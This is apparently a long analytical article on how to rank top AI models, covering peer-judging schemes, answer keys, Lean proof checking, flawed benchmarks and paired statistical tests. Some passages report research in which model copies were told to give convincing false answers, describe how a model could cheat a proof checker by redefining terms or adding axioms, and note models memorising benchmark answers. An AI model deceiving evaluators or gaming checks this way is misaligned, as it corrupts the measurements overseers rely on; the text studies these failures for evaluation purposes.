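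Another test used six weak judges and two strong ones. Estimating each judge's sensitivity raised the rank correlation with a reference ranking from 0.83 to 0.92. That reference came from applying the same method to all the data, so the test shows that the method can reach a similar ranking from less data, but not that the ranking is right.

The two strong judges in that test received the highest sensitivities, 3.5 and 2.9. Xu, Tan and colleagues had picked them as good judges beforehand, so the high values may reflect real quality. However, both models come from Moonshot AI, and the method assumes that judges make independent errors. Two related judges that make the same mistakes would agree with each other and look more reliable than they are.

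### Twelve models write and mark their own test

In *PeerRank* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026), the models also write the questions. Twelve models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, each wrote 35 questions about facts, reasoning, current events, creative tasks and practical problems. Each model answered all 420 questions, with web search results supplied for those on current events. The models then marked every answer from 1 to 10 without web access. A model's score is the average mark from the other 11.

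The models marked the answers three times, so the researchers could measure the effects of showing the models' names and of keeping the answers in a fixed order. The final ranking uses the round with hidden names and shuffled answers. Each round produced up to 55,440 marks, not counting those that models gave themselves. Margalit and colleagues also converted marks into 254,195 pairwise results for an Elo ranking, but these aren't additional judgements.

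Three of the five researchers work at Caura.ai, the company that publishes the PeerRank software, so they have an interest in good results. The most useful evidence is therefore the comparison with answer keys. On 264 questions from TruthfulQA, a model's accuracy had a correlation of 0.904 with its average mark from the other models and 0.538 with the marks it gave itself. On 611 school mathematics problems, the correlation between accuracy and marks from the other models was 0.873.

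With only 12 models, these correlations are imprecise. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.69 to 0.97 for the 0.904 and about −0.05 to 0.85 for the 0.538. Correlations across models of mixed ability are also weak evidence about the order at the top, where Margalit and colleagues found the first two nearly tied. The ranking also depended on the formula used. The rank correlation between the average marks and the Elo ranking was only 0.755, and some models moved several places.

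Stronger models tended to mark more harshly, with a correlation of −0.755 between a model's score and the average mark it gave others. This can distort the ranking because no model receives its own marks. Suppose all 12 models are equally good, but 11 of them average 8.5 in the marks they give and one averages 7. The harsh judge receives only marks of 8.5, while each of the others receives ten marks of 8.5 and one of 7, for an average of 8.36. The harsh judge comes first by 0.14 points only because it doesn't receive its own marks. This effect could also account for part of the correlation that Margalit and colleagues report. Subtracting each judge's average mark before combining them would remove most of this distortion.

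On average, models scored only 0.04 points higher on their own questions than on other models' questions, so writing the questions gave them no obvious unfair advantage. But nobody removed duplicate questions or balanced their difficulty, and most of the reasoning and factual questions were too easy to separate the models. The current-events questions caused the most disagreement, so the ranking may depend more on how well models use search results than on how well they solve hard problems.

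### Scoring an answer by what it predicts

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses peer prediction, a method from economics for getting honest answers out of a crowd when nobody can check them. An answer earns points if it helps to predict what the other models answered, so no model has to judge which answer is better.

The model under evaluation is the source, and another model is the target. A third model, the expert, makes the predictions, and it can be much weaker than the other two. For each question:

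1. The expert estimates how likely the target was to give the answer it gave.
2. The expert sees the source's answer and makes the estimate again.
3. The source earns the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities.

In symbols,

reward = log P(target's answer, given the source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

If the source's answer raises the probability of the target's answer from 0.25 to 0.50, the source's reward is log 2, about 0.69. The reward is 0 for an empty answer that leaves the probability at 0.25, and -0.69 for a misleading answer that lowers it to 0.125. The roles rotate until every model has been the source for every other, and each model's rewards add up to its score. With several experts, the procedure repeats for each one.

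The probability covers the target's whole text, including its reasoning. Qiu and colleagues first give the expert three other questions with both models' answers, as examples of how the two usually respond. The method needs probabilities only from the expert, so an evaluator could use a small open model to rank closed ones.

### Why honesty pays, and what that leaves out

Under this scoring rule, a model can report the answer it believes or change it according to some rule, but honesty gives it the highest expected score if everyone else is honest. Honesty by everyone is therefore stable, meaning that no model gains by deviating alone, and no other stable arrangement gives any model a higher expected score. Both results assume that all the models and experts share the same beliefs about how everyone's answers are related, which Qiu and colleagues describe as one joint probability distribution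 over all the answers.

The proof relies on the expected reward being equal to the mutual information between two answers, which is how much one reveals about the other. Changing an answer by a rule can remove some of that information but can't add any. However, models can sometimes earn the same expected reward by answering dishonestly. For example, if every model swapped "yes" and "no", their answers would predict one another just as well as before.

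Real models don't share the same beliefs, because they learn from different data. A second theorem shows that honesty is still nearly the best strategy if there are many models and experts, all drawn from the same population. This is little help to an evaluator ranking a handful of frontier models. The theorems also concern models that try to maximize this score, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that, going by the theory alone, the method should work only for models trained on it. Even an honest model may be wrong, because it reports what it believes.

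Mutual information is the same in both directions, which also limits how it can rank models. If A's answer doubles the probability of B's, then by Bayes' rule B's answer doubles the probability of A's. An expert whose estimates follow the rules of probability would therefore give A and B the same reward for predicting each other. Any difference between their scores must come from how well they predict other models' answers, or from inconsistencies in the expert's estimates. As with the triplet method, comparing the best two models only with each other can't show which is better.

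### Why weaker experts did better

Qiu and colleagues tested resistance to deception by telling some copies of a model to answer honestly and others to give convincing false answers, then measuring how well the scores distinguished the two groups. When an ordinary judge marked the answers from 1 to 10, its marks were worse than random guesses for deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction got better as the size gap between the expert and the models widened, and still worked when the models were over 100 times the expert's size.

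They explain this by comparing the expert to a juror and the source to a witness. A capable juror can mostly work out the answer alone, so the witness makes little difference. A weak juror depends on the witness, so an honest witness helps a lot and a dishonest one does a lot of harm. The difference between the two witnesses' scores is therefore larger with a weak juror, which makes the dishonest witness easier to spot.

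The pattern isn't perfectly regular. With honest and deceptive copies of Qwen2.5 7B, a 0.5B expert from the same family gave the honest copy the higher score on 80% of questions, but a 3B expert did so on only 44%. The researchers also mixed models from different families to check that peer prediction doesn't just reward models for resembling one another, and weaker experts still had the advantage.

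The evidence that peer prediction can rank models by capability is weaker. With Mistral 7B as the expert and about 37,000 questions, scores tended to rise with model size across the 8B, 70B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1. Those three models are much further apart in capability than the leading models of rival companies. Across models and topics, the correlation between scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

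In another test, Qiu and colleagues correlated each answer's score with whether the answer was correct. The answers came from models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters.

| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Ordinary judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135M | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360M | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5B | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1B | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3B | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7B | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues point out that correlations with a yes/no outcome tend to be low, but that doesn't explain why the sign changes. With the 7B expert, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. The researchers recommend trying several experts on questions with known answers and keeping the best. This is sensible, but it requires some true labels, and an expert that works well on those questions may fail on harder ones.

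### When only the strongest model is right

One hard case can test all four methods. Models A to E answer 100 four-option questions. All five are right on 80 of them. On the other 20, only A is right, and B, C, D and E all choose the same wrong option. An accurate method would give A a score of 100 and the others 80.

When the triplet method compares A, B and C, B votes against A because it agrees with C on all 100 questions and with A on only 80. C votes against A for the same reason. A finishes worst in every group of three that includes it. Both procedures rank A last, and the full procedure also reduces A's reputation to zero, so A's verdicts no longer count.

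If each judge prefers an answer that matches its own and calls a tie when both or neither do, then B, C, D and E will prefer one another's answers to A's on the 20 disputed questions, and A will prefer its own. The judge-aware framework would then rank A last and push A's sensitivity towards zero, because the correct ranking would require negative sensitivities for the four judges that are wrong, which the framework rules out. In one of their analyses, Xu, Tan and colleagues dropped a judge with a sensitivity near zero because it made the calculation unstable, but doing that here would remove A, the only judge that was right.

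Suppose every model in PeerRank gives 9 to an answer it agrees with and 3 to one it doesn't. Model A receives 9 on 80 questions and 3 on 20, for an average of 7.8. Each of the other models receives 9 on every question from three judges and an average of 7.8 from A, for an overall average of 8.7.

In peer prediction, suppose the expert has learned that B, C, D and E always agree with one another and that A agrees with them 80% of the time. Before it sees a source's answer, it gives each option a 25% chance. After seeing B's answer, it can predict C's with certainty, so B scores log(1/0.25), or 1.39. After seeing A's answer, it gives the same option an 80% chance, so A scores log(0.80/0.25), or 1.16, when the others agree with it. When they don't, the expert has given their answer only a 6.7% chance, and A scores log(0.067/0.25), or −1.32. A's average score is 0.67.

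| Method | Result for A | Result for each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Triplet method | Worst in all six of its groups | Never worse than A |
| Judge-aware framework | Lowest strength, sensitivity near zero | Higher strength |
| PeerRank | 7.8 | 8.7 |
| Peer prediction (average reward) | 0.67 | 1.21 |

Qiu and colleagues suggest that someone who gets a tricky question right can often guess where others will go wrong, which could raise A's score under peer prediction. If A's answer let the expert predict the others' mistake every time, A would earn 1.39 per prediction, but B, C, D and E already earn that much from one another. A could overtake them only if the expert could predict their answers from A's but not A's from theirs. An expert with consistent probabilities couldn't do this, but a real expert might, because its estimates are imperfect.

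An experiment with one honest copy of Llama 3.1 8B and three deceptive ones comes closest to this case. With Mistral 7B as the expert, the deceptive copies scored higher than the honest one, as they did with two of each. With the much smaller SmolLM 360M as the expert, honest copies did better when the numbers were equal, but results were mixed at three deceptive copies to one honest one. A shared misconception could be harder to overcome than deliberate deception, because deceptive models may each invent a different falsehood.

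The example is extreme because the four weaker models share all their mistakes. In the triplet method, if A is always right, B ranks A above C as long as the questions that B gets right and C gets wrong outnumber those on which B and C give the same wrong answer. Suppose C makes 20 mistakes. B is right on 12 of those questions, gives the same wrong answer as C on five, and gives a different wrong answer on three. B then agrees with A on seven more questions than with C, so it correctly ranks A above C. But the margin is likely to be smaller among the top models, because more capable models share more of their errors.

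A may also fare better under PeerRank and the judge-aware framework than the example assumes, because their judges read the answers and a good explanation could change their judgment. Lin and colleagues found that judges were fairly good at accepting correct answers to questions they had gotten wrong themselves. Explanations have no effect in the triplet method when it only counts matching answers.

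Without an answer key, an evaluator can still find the questions that decide the ranking, because they are the ones where a single model disagrees with all the others. In the example, this happens on 20 of the 100 questions. The models' votes can't show whether the dissenting model is the best or the worst, but experts could find out by settling only those 20 questions.

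## Exact checks

When one model disagrees with all the others, a mechanical check can show whether that model is right. The check can be much simpler than the model, so the evaluator doesn't need a stronger judge. Where such checks exist, they are probably the best evidence about the strongest models. But people make mistakes when writing them, and those mistakes matter most at the top of a ranking, where a handful of questions can decide the order. Tests also become less useful as models improve, and nobody can write an exact check for most of the work people want from a model.

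### Why checking can take less skill than solving

To factor 8,051 by hand, you can divide it by one prime number after another until the 23rd, which is 83, goes in exactly. If someone claims that the factors are 83 and 97, a single multiplication confirms it. For suitably chosen numbers of 600 digits, nobody knows a practical way to find the factors on an ordinary computer, but a phone can multiply them back together in an instant. (The multiplication doesn't show that the factors are prime, which takes a separate check.)

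Some unsolved problems in mathematics ask for a concrete object, such as a graph or an algorithm, that is hard to find but easy to check. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) calls this a generator–verifier gap and points out that most open problems don't have one, because they ask for a proof of a general statement. For example, checking individual cases can't prove a conjecture about every whole number, though one exception would refute it. Even when a problem does ask for a concrete object, that object may not exist. In one set of 50 such problems, 10% to 40% have no solution of the required kind, by its creators' estimate.

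### What each check verifies and what it assumes

| Check | What it verifies | What the evaluator assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | The final answer matches the key | The key is right, and the model didn't guess or remember the answer |
| Unit tests | The code works on the tested inputs | The tests cover the whole request and nothing else |
| Formal proof checker | The proof follows from the axioms | The formal statement matches the intended question |
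| Later outcome | The predicted event did or didn't happen | There are enough outcomes, and the prediction didn't affect them |

FrontierMath, a set of several hundred original mathematics problems from the research organization Epoch AI, uses an answer key. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. The model submits a short program that returns its answer. Comparing that answer with the key usually takes no mathematical skill. Because the reasoning isn't graded, a faulty argument that happens to reach the right answer earns full credit.

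SWE-bench, a coding benchmark from 2023, uses unit tests, which run code and compare the result with the expected one. Each problem comes from a bug report or request that programmers had already resolved in an open-source project. The model gets the report and the old code, but not the tests. Its solution must pass tests that the old code failed, without breaking anything that used to work.

An evaluator can't score a forecast until the outcome is known, and one outcome is weak evidence of whether the probability was accurate. Suppose some events each have a 70% chance of happening, and one model forecasts 70% for all of them while another forecasts 60%. With squared-error scoring, it takes about 340 independent outcomes for the better model's expected lead to reach twice its standard error. Some outcomes can never be observed. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) point out in *Evaluating Superhuman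 Models with Consistency Checks* that nobody can check a prediction that a suspect will reoffend if the suspect is in jail.

Games with fixed rules also have outcomes that a program can verify, and they finish much sooner.

### From a proof to a Lean file

Experts have to read an ordinary proof to judge it, but a program can check one written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. That program, Lean's kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and from results it has already checked.

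*FrontierMath Erdős* uses Lean to test models on 68 conjectures that Paul Erdős, a 20th-century mathematician, posed or popularized. All were open in August 2026. A model has to prove either the conjecture or its negation, so it can succeed even if the conjecture is false.

A model could try to cheat by redefining a term so that the conjecture becomes trivially true, or by adding the conjecture itself as an axiom. To prevent this, Adamczewski and Bloom use a program called Comparator. It requires the statement and all its definitions to match a trusted copy, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and rechecks the whole proof with the kernel. The evaluator must still trust the kernel, Comparator and the isolated environment they run in. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI says that Lean surely has bugs but expects them to let a false proof through only very rarely.

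A mistake in the formal statement seems more likely. Fifty of the 68 statements came from an open library maintained by Google DeepMind. Epoch had AI write the other 18, and Bloom, who runs the main website on Erdős problems, reviewed them. Epoch warns that its staff aren't Lean experts and that errors may remain.

A correct formal statement may capture only one reading of a question. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which an AI system worked on a question from Erdős about "density", which has several possible meanings. The system disproved the statement under one meaning and proved it under another, while a third version is still open. Lean could confirm both results, but not which version Erdős had meant.

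Lean also tests how well a model can formalize its arguments. When an OpenAI model resolved an Erdős problem about distances between points, its ordinary proof was 18 pages long. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it needed a deep result that Lean's library didn't contain. A model that finds the right argument but can't formalize it within the budget scores zero, so it may rank below a model that is weaker at mathematics but better at Lean.

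### Tests that reject correct solutions

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and keeping 500. By early 2026, progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports on a review of the 138 problems that the company's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%).

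In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the task didn't specify. One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that appeared nowhere in the task, so a working solution that used a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests required features beyond those the task described. One task described a single bug, but its tests covered three.

Those 82 problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved all the others but couldn't guess the hidden requirements would score 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time.

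A flawed test can reward the model that has memorized the most, which isn't necessarily the strongest. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them showed that it knew about a later release of the software. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the whole field had gained in six months. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had also memorized parts of the benchmark.

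The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the other 362 problems, which OpenAI didn't audit. Because OpenAI chose problems that a model had often failed, the audit was also likely to miss tests that are too easy to pass.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks out of 731, while engineers found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. OpenAI has an interest in the result because its own models take the test, but the engineers were harsher than its agents.

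The highest-scoring model on SWE-Bench Pro passed 80.3% of the tasks. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, it must have passed at least 75 broken ones. It may have guessed the hidden requirements or remembered the original solutions. Some tests were also too lax, which the engineers considered the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks.

FrontierMath had even more errors, although experts had written and vetted its problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. The June revision corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, for a total of 42%. It affected 19 of the 50 problems in Tier 4, the hardest tier.

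Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article on a vendor's blog, reports that all scores rose after the revision but the ranking stayed broadly the same. That would be expected if the errors had lowered all the models' scores by about the same amount. Models with close scores may still have changed places.

### How a 5% error rate changes the order

A wrong answer in the key takes points from models that are right and gives points to models that make the same mistake. If e is the share of questions with a wrong key, then

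reported score = true score + e × (w − r)

Here r is the share of those faulty questions that the model answers correctly, and w is the share on which it gives the key's wrong answer. In this example, a test has 200 questions and the key is wrong on ten of them:

| Model | Right on the 190 sound questions | Right on the 10 faulty ones | Matches the wrong key | True score | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
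| Perfect | 190 | 10 | 0 | 100% | 95% |
| A | 186 | 10 | 0 | 98% | 93% |
| B | 184 | 6 | 4 | 95% | 94% |
| C | 184 | 0 | 10 | 92% | 97% |

A perfect model can't score more than 95%, because the key is wrong on the other 5% of questions. Model B overtakes model A because it shares four of the key's mistakes, and model C ranks first because it has memorized the key. On the faulty questions, models are graded against wrong answers, as they could be by a weaker judge.

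The same errors would hardly matter for a model that is right half the time, since it would be marked wrong on about 100 questions anyway. Model A is marked wrong on only 14, and it answered ten of those correctly. As with a judge that is wrong 5% of the time, the ranking is certain to be correct only if the true gap is more than ten points, and top models are often only a point or two apart.

An evaluator can look for these errors by having experts recheck the questions that several top models get "wrong", especially if the models all give the same answer. The experts should also recheck some questions that the models get "right", because otherwise they will find only the errors that lower scores.

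### From 5% to 97.6% in 14 months

Correcting a test doesn't help for long if the models soon solve all of it. The Chinese outlet QbitAI (2026) reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 was about 5% when it launched in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. Part of the increase may come from the corrections, because the old errors could have kept even a perfect model well below 100%.

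Two of the 43 corrected problems are public, which leaves 41 for scoring. A score of 97.6% therefore means 40 correct answers, and a rival could beat it by only one. Even if all the problems were sound, a lead of one would be far too small to show which model is better.

A sign test shows how large the lead has to be. It counts only the problems that one model solves and the other doesn't, and calculates how often tossing a fair coin would give a result at least as one-sided. If one model solves five problems that its rival misses, and the rival solves none that the first model misses, the probability is 6.25%. With six, it falls to 3.1%, below the usual 5% threshold. A model with a perfect score is therefore clearly ahead only of rivals that solve 35 or fewer of the 41 problems.

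Claude Fable 5 led the corrected tier in June with 88%, or 36 problems. GPT-6 Astra solved 40, but the four extra problems aren't enough to pass this test, even if Astra solved everything Fable 5 did.

Results also vary from one run to the next. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of the original 48 private problems in each of two runs, and eight different problems across both.

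OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to part of it, which at that time included 28 of the 48 problems, with their solutions. This doesn't mean that OpenAI trained on them. Comparing its models' results on those 28 problems with their results on the 20 that Epoch withheld would be a useful check, but so few problems could reveal only a large advantage.

When the top models solve every problem, an evaluator can still have a judge compare how they solved them. The evaluator can instead look for harder problems, the hardest of which are those nobody has solved.

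### Two solved problems out of 68

Unsolved problems have no known ceiling, and no solution exists for a model to memorize. Bloom chose the 68 conjectures in *FrontierMath Erdős* because he considered them the most difficult and interesting still open. A human's solution to one of them would deserve publication in a high-level journal.

Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5) solved none.

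This shows that Astra can solve research problems that matter to mathematicians, but it is weak evidence that Astra is the best of the five, and it doesn't rank the other four. By the same sign test, a lead of two to zero would arise by chance 50% of the time. A model with a true success rate of 4.3%, which is higher than the 2.9% Astra achieved, would still fail all 68 attempts about one time in 20.

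Astra succeeded in all six attempts at one of the two solved problems and all four attempts at the other, counting later, less systematic runs, so it wasn't just lucky. Its rivals had only one attempt at each, and a model that can solve a problem half the time has an even chance of failing a single attempt. It would take only a few more runs of each rival on these two problems to find out whether Astra's lead on them is real, but those runs wouldn't show which model is better at other problems.

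With larger budgets and more attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 problems. This took over $220,000 of computing, compared with about $20,000 for its official run. The other models didn't get larger budgets or extra attempts, so Adamczewski and Bloom rightly leave the additional solutions out of the score.

The budget also affects the ranking. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices, so the researchers used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half as high. This let Astra spend nearly twice as much as intended, so they later excluded a third solution, which had cost $405. A fixed dollar budget also lets a cheaper model do more work on each problem. That is fair for comparing results for the money, but it may not identify the most capable model.

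A test made of unsolved problems shrinks as people and models solve them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of its 68 problems had been solved by 29 October 2026, many of them in OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. Later models may learn these solutions in training. Epoch suggests removing any problem solved before a new model's training data ends and comparing all models on the rest.

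This biases the comparison towards new models. If an older model solved a problem before that date, the problem is no longer in the comparison. Unless someone runs the older model again, it scores zero on the remaining problems, so a new model can only tie or beat it. Running every model afresh on those problems would be fairer, although the older models have already failed them.

### Proving a model wrong without knowing the answer

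Fluri and colleagues proposed consistency checks for questions whose answers nobody can verify. The evaluator asks several related questions whose true answers must fit together in a known way. For example, a team can't win a tournament without getting through the group stage. If a model gives the team a 50% chance of winning and a 40% chance of getting through, at least one of the forecasts is wrong, though the check doesn't show which.

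Researchers tested the consistency of Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human. Its evaluation of a position runs from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. When a position has no pawns and no castling, rotating or mirroring the board changes nothing about the game, so the evaluation should stay the same. In a test of 200,000 such positions, it changed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases. In a position from a real game, Leela estimated a 68% chance of winning, but this fell to zero after the move Leela had recommended.

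A chess beginner can recognize these mistakes, which makes the method attractive for judging the strongest models. But fewer contradictions don't necessarily mean a better model. Fluri and colleagues found that the consistency of superhuman chess programs doesn't always match their playing strength. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question would pass many consistency checks even though its forecasts would be useless.

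A developer can also improve a model's result on one check without improving the model. The table shows how often forecasts by two older OpenAI models broke a rule by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the last column, the researchers told GPT-4 to also consider the opposite question before answering.

| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
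| Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Conditional probabilities fit together (Bayes' rule) | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

The instruction nearly eliminated violations of the first rule but didn't help with the other two. Consistency checks are therefore better for finding errors in a leading model than for deciding which model leads. They may also get harder to use as models improve, because contradictions will become rarer. A targeted search for bad chess positions found up to nine times as many large contradictions as random sampling.

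### When old questions are enough

Consistency checks don't require known answers. An evaluator may have many questions with known answers but suspect that the models saw them in training. In *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, Talwar (2026) works out when such questions can still show how accurate a model is.

Suppose two models have memorized every answer in a test, but one gets every other question right and the other gets them all wrong. Their test results are identical, so the evaluator can't tell them apart. The test is enough only if it already contains nearly everything people will ask. A transport company's chatbot, for example, may get the same question about the price of a monthly pass thousands of times, so memorizing the right answer is useful. Talwar proves that old questions are enough if, and essentially only if, a limited number of distinct questions makes up nearly all of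 the use. The problems that separate top models usually don't meet this condition, since each may come up only once.

If a task has a known structure, new questions can help test a model even without an answer key. Suppose the task is to multiply by 7, and the old test includes 3, with the answer 21. A model that has memorized this answer but otherwise multiplies by 8 will pass. To catch the error, the evaluator can have the model multiply two new numbers that differ by 3, such as 103 and 100, and subtract the results. The model answers 824 and 800, and the difference is 24 instead of 21. Methods of this kind are called self-correctors. They still require enough old answers to identify the right rule. Talwar's examples are all simple mathematical functions, and nobody has a similar rule for legal advice.

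These results concern a model's absolute score, and a ranking can still be correct when the scores are wrong. Talwar cites work by Recht and colleagues, who found that image models scored lower on new images than on a well-known benchmark but stayed in largely the same order. This finding is less reassuring for language models from rival companies, because they may have memorized different amounts of a test.

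*A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models* (Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues, 2026) examines which measures allow an evaluator to pick the better of two models from a limited amount of fresh data. A single test with a bounded score, such as whether a program runs correctly, always does, to any precision the evaluator has enough data for. If the measure is instead the worst result over a very rich set of tests, the guarantee is much weaker, and the chosen model may be up to three times as far from the truth as the rejected one. Some measures of how closely a model matches real data offer no guarantee at all, because an event too rare to appear in the sample can decide the result. A pass rate avoids this problem because rare events barely affect it, but this also means it reveals little about rare disasters.

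### Work without a check

An evaluator can check only parts of most work people value, such as whether the sources exist or the code runs. A report can pass all of these checks and still fail to answer the question. Tasks with exact checks may also favour models whose developers trained them on similar tasks, using the checks to reward right answers.

A ranking based on exact checks in one field may not hold in another. GPT-6 Astra leads on mathematics benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, but it scored below its predecessor on Artificial Analysis' version of GDPval, which covers office work.

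Even in mathematics, a proof checker gives the same result for a routine proof and a brilliant one. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think Astra's six disproofs of one conjecture contain three distinct arguments, and they expect a proper assessment to take time. They also point out that the benchmark tests only whether a model can solve problems, while in much of mathematics the harder part is finding the right question.

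## Ordering the top models of one family

Some of the closest comparisons are between models from the same developer, which often score within a point or two of each other and fail many of the same questions. Those shared mistakes make the models poor judges of one another, but they also make a question-by-question comparison more precise. The order can still change with the task, the effort setting or the software around the model, so it is often right to report a tie or a partial order.

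### What names and prices suggest

In November 2026, Anthropic's main models are Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. According to Goel's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities*, Anthropic recommends Opus for most work, Fable or Mythos for more complex tasks, and Sonnet or Haiku for less demanding ones. These recommendations are only a rough guide to which model is stronger.

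Fable and Mythos are one model sold under two names. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) says the 5.1 versions differ only in their safeguards, and Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2* says the same of the 5.2 versions.

Price and size can mislead too. Anthropic claims in *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) that Sonnet 5 performs close to the more expensive Opus 4.8. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 of its Intelligence Index in October, Sonnet 5.5 led every other model, including Opus 5.5, on a test of long office projects. Fable 5.2 costs 20% less than Fable 5.1 but scores 69.9% on the coding test FrontierSWE v2, compared with 56.3% for Fable 5.1, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. A gap that wide would be clear on a test of about 95 tasks, so models in the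 same family aren't always close. Google has replaced its Pro and Flash labels with Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), and the new names don't suggest any order.

A newer version isn't ahead on every test either. R&D World (2026) compiled these scores from Anthropic's documents:

| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Mythos Preview (older) |
|---|---|---|---|
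| SWE-bench Pro | 80.3 | 80.0 | 77.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.5 | 95.0 | 93.9 |
| OSWorld-Verified (computer use) | 85.0 | 85.0 | 85.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 88.0 | 84.3 | not given |

Mythos 5 scored 0.4 points below its predecessor on computer use, a gap too small to show that the older model is better. The scores of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, in the first two columns, differ by up to half a point on three tests even though they are the same model apart from their safeguards. They differ by 3.7 points on the fourth test, where the safeguards may have blocked some tasks.

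### A lead of 1.2 points

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many academic fields. Vellum, a company that makes tools for AI developers, reproduced these scores from Anthropic's September announcement:

| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% |
| Fable 5 | 57.8% | 63.8% |
| Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% |

With tools, Fable 5.1 leads Fable 5 by 1.2 points. If each model answered all 2,500 questions once and the two runs are treated as independent, the standard error of the gap is

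√(0.650 × 0.350 / 2,500 + 0.638 × 0.362 / 2,500) ≈ 1.35 points

With tools, Fable 5.1's lead is smaller than its standard error, so it could easily be chance. Without tools, the lead is 3.1 points with a standard error of 1.39. That is 2.2 standard errors, enough to put Fable 5.1 ahead by the usual threshold. Fable 5 and Opus 5 are too close to separate with or without tools.

### Comparing siblings question by question

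The calculation above treats the two models as if they had taken different tests. When they answer the same questions, the evaluator can compare them on each one. In this example, model A gets 90% of 500 questions right and model B gets 88%:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 425 | 25 |
| A wrong | 15 | 35 |

Ignoring the pairing gives a standard error of 1.98 points for the two-point gap, so z, the gap divided by its standard error, is about 1.0. With pairing, as in the sign test, only the 40 questions on which the models differ count:

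z = (A alone right − B alone right) / √(A alone right + B alone right) = (25 − 15) / √40 ≈ 1.6

If the two models' mistakes were unrelated, they would differ on about 98 questions instead of 40, and the same ten-question lead would give a z of 1.0, as in the unpaired calculation. In this example, the overlap in their mistakes raises z as much as making the test about 2.4 times longer would.

A z of 1.6 is below the usual threshold of 1.96. A fair coin tossed 40 times would split at least as unevenly as 25 to 15 about 15% of the time. If the pattern continued, the lead would reach the threshold at about 770 questions with pairing and 1,880 without it.

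A 1.2-point lead on Humanity's Last Exam is 30 of its 2,500 questions. That lead would be statistically significant if Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 differed on no more than 234 questions, with one model right and the other wrong. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would differ on about 1,150. The true number is probably somewhere in between, but it can't be calculated from the percentages alone. Anthropic could settle whether the lead is significant by publishing which questions each model got right.

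Pairing works less well if the verdicts are unreliable. In one experiment in *Beyond Leaderboards*, a judge model changed its verdict on 16.2% of items when it judged them again. With that judge, two identical sets of 500 answers would seem to differ on 81 questions. If those random differences were added to the 40 in the example, z would fall from 1.6 to 0.9, slightly below the unpaired figure.

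Models also vary from run to run, as GPT-5 Pro did on FrontierMath. Averaging several runs per question reduces this variation, but it doesn't help if the questions happen to suit one model in the family.

The 40 disputed questions are also few enough for experts to recheck by hand, in case the answer key is wrong.

### Item response theory

One test rarely covers everything an evaluator cares about, and different models have often been run on different tests. Item response theory (IRT), which was developed to compare students who took different exams, places ability and difficulty on a single scale, so that a score depends on the difference between them.

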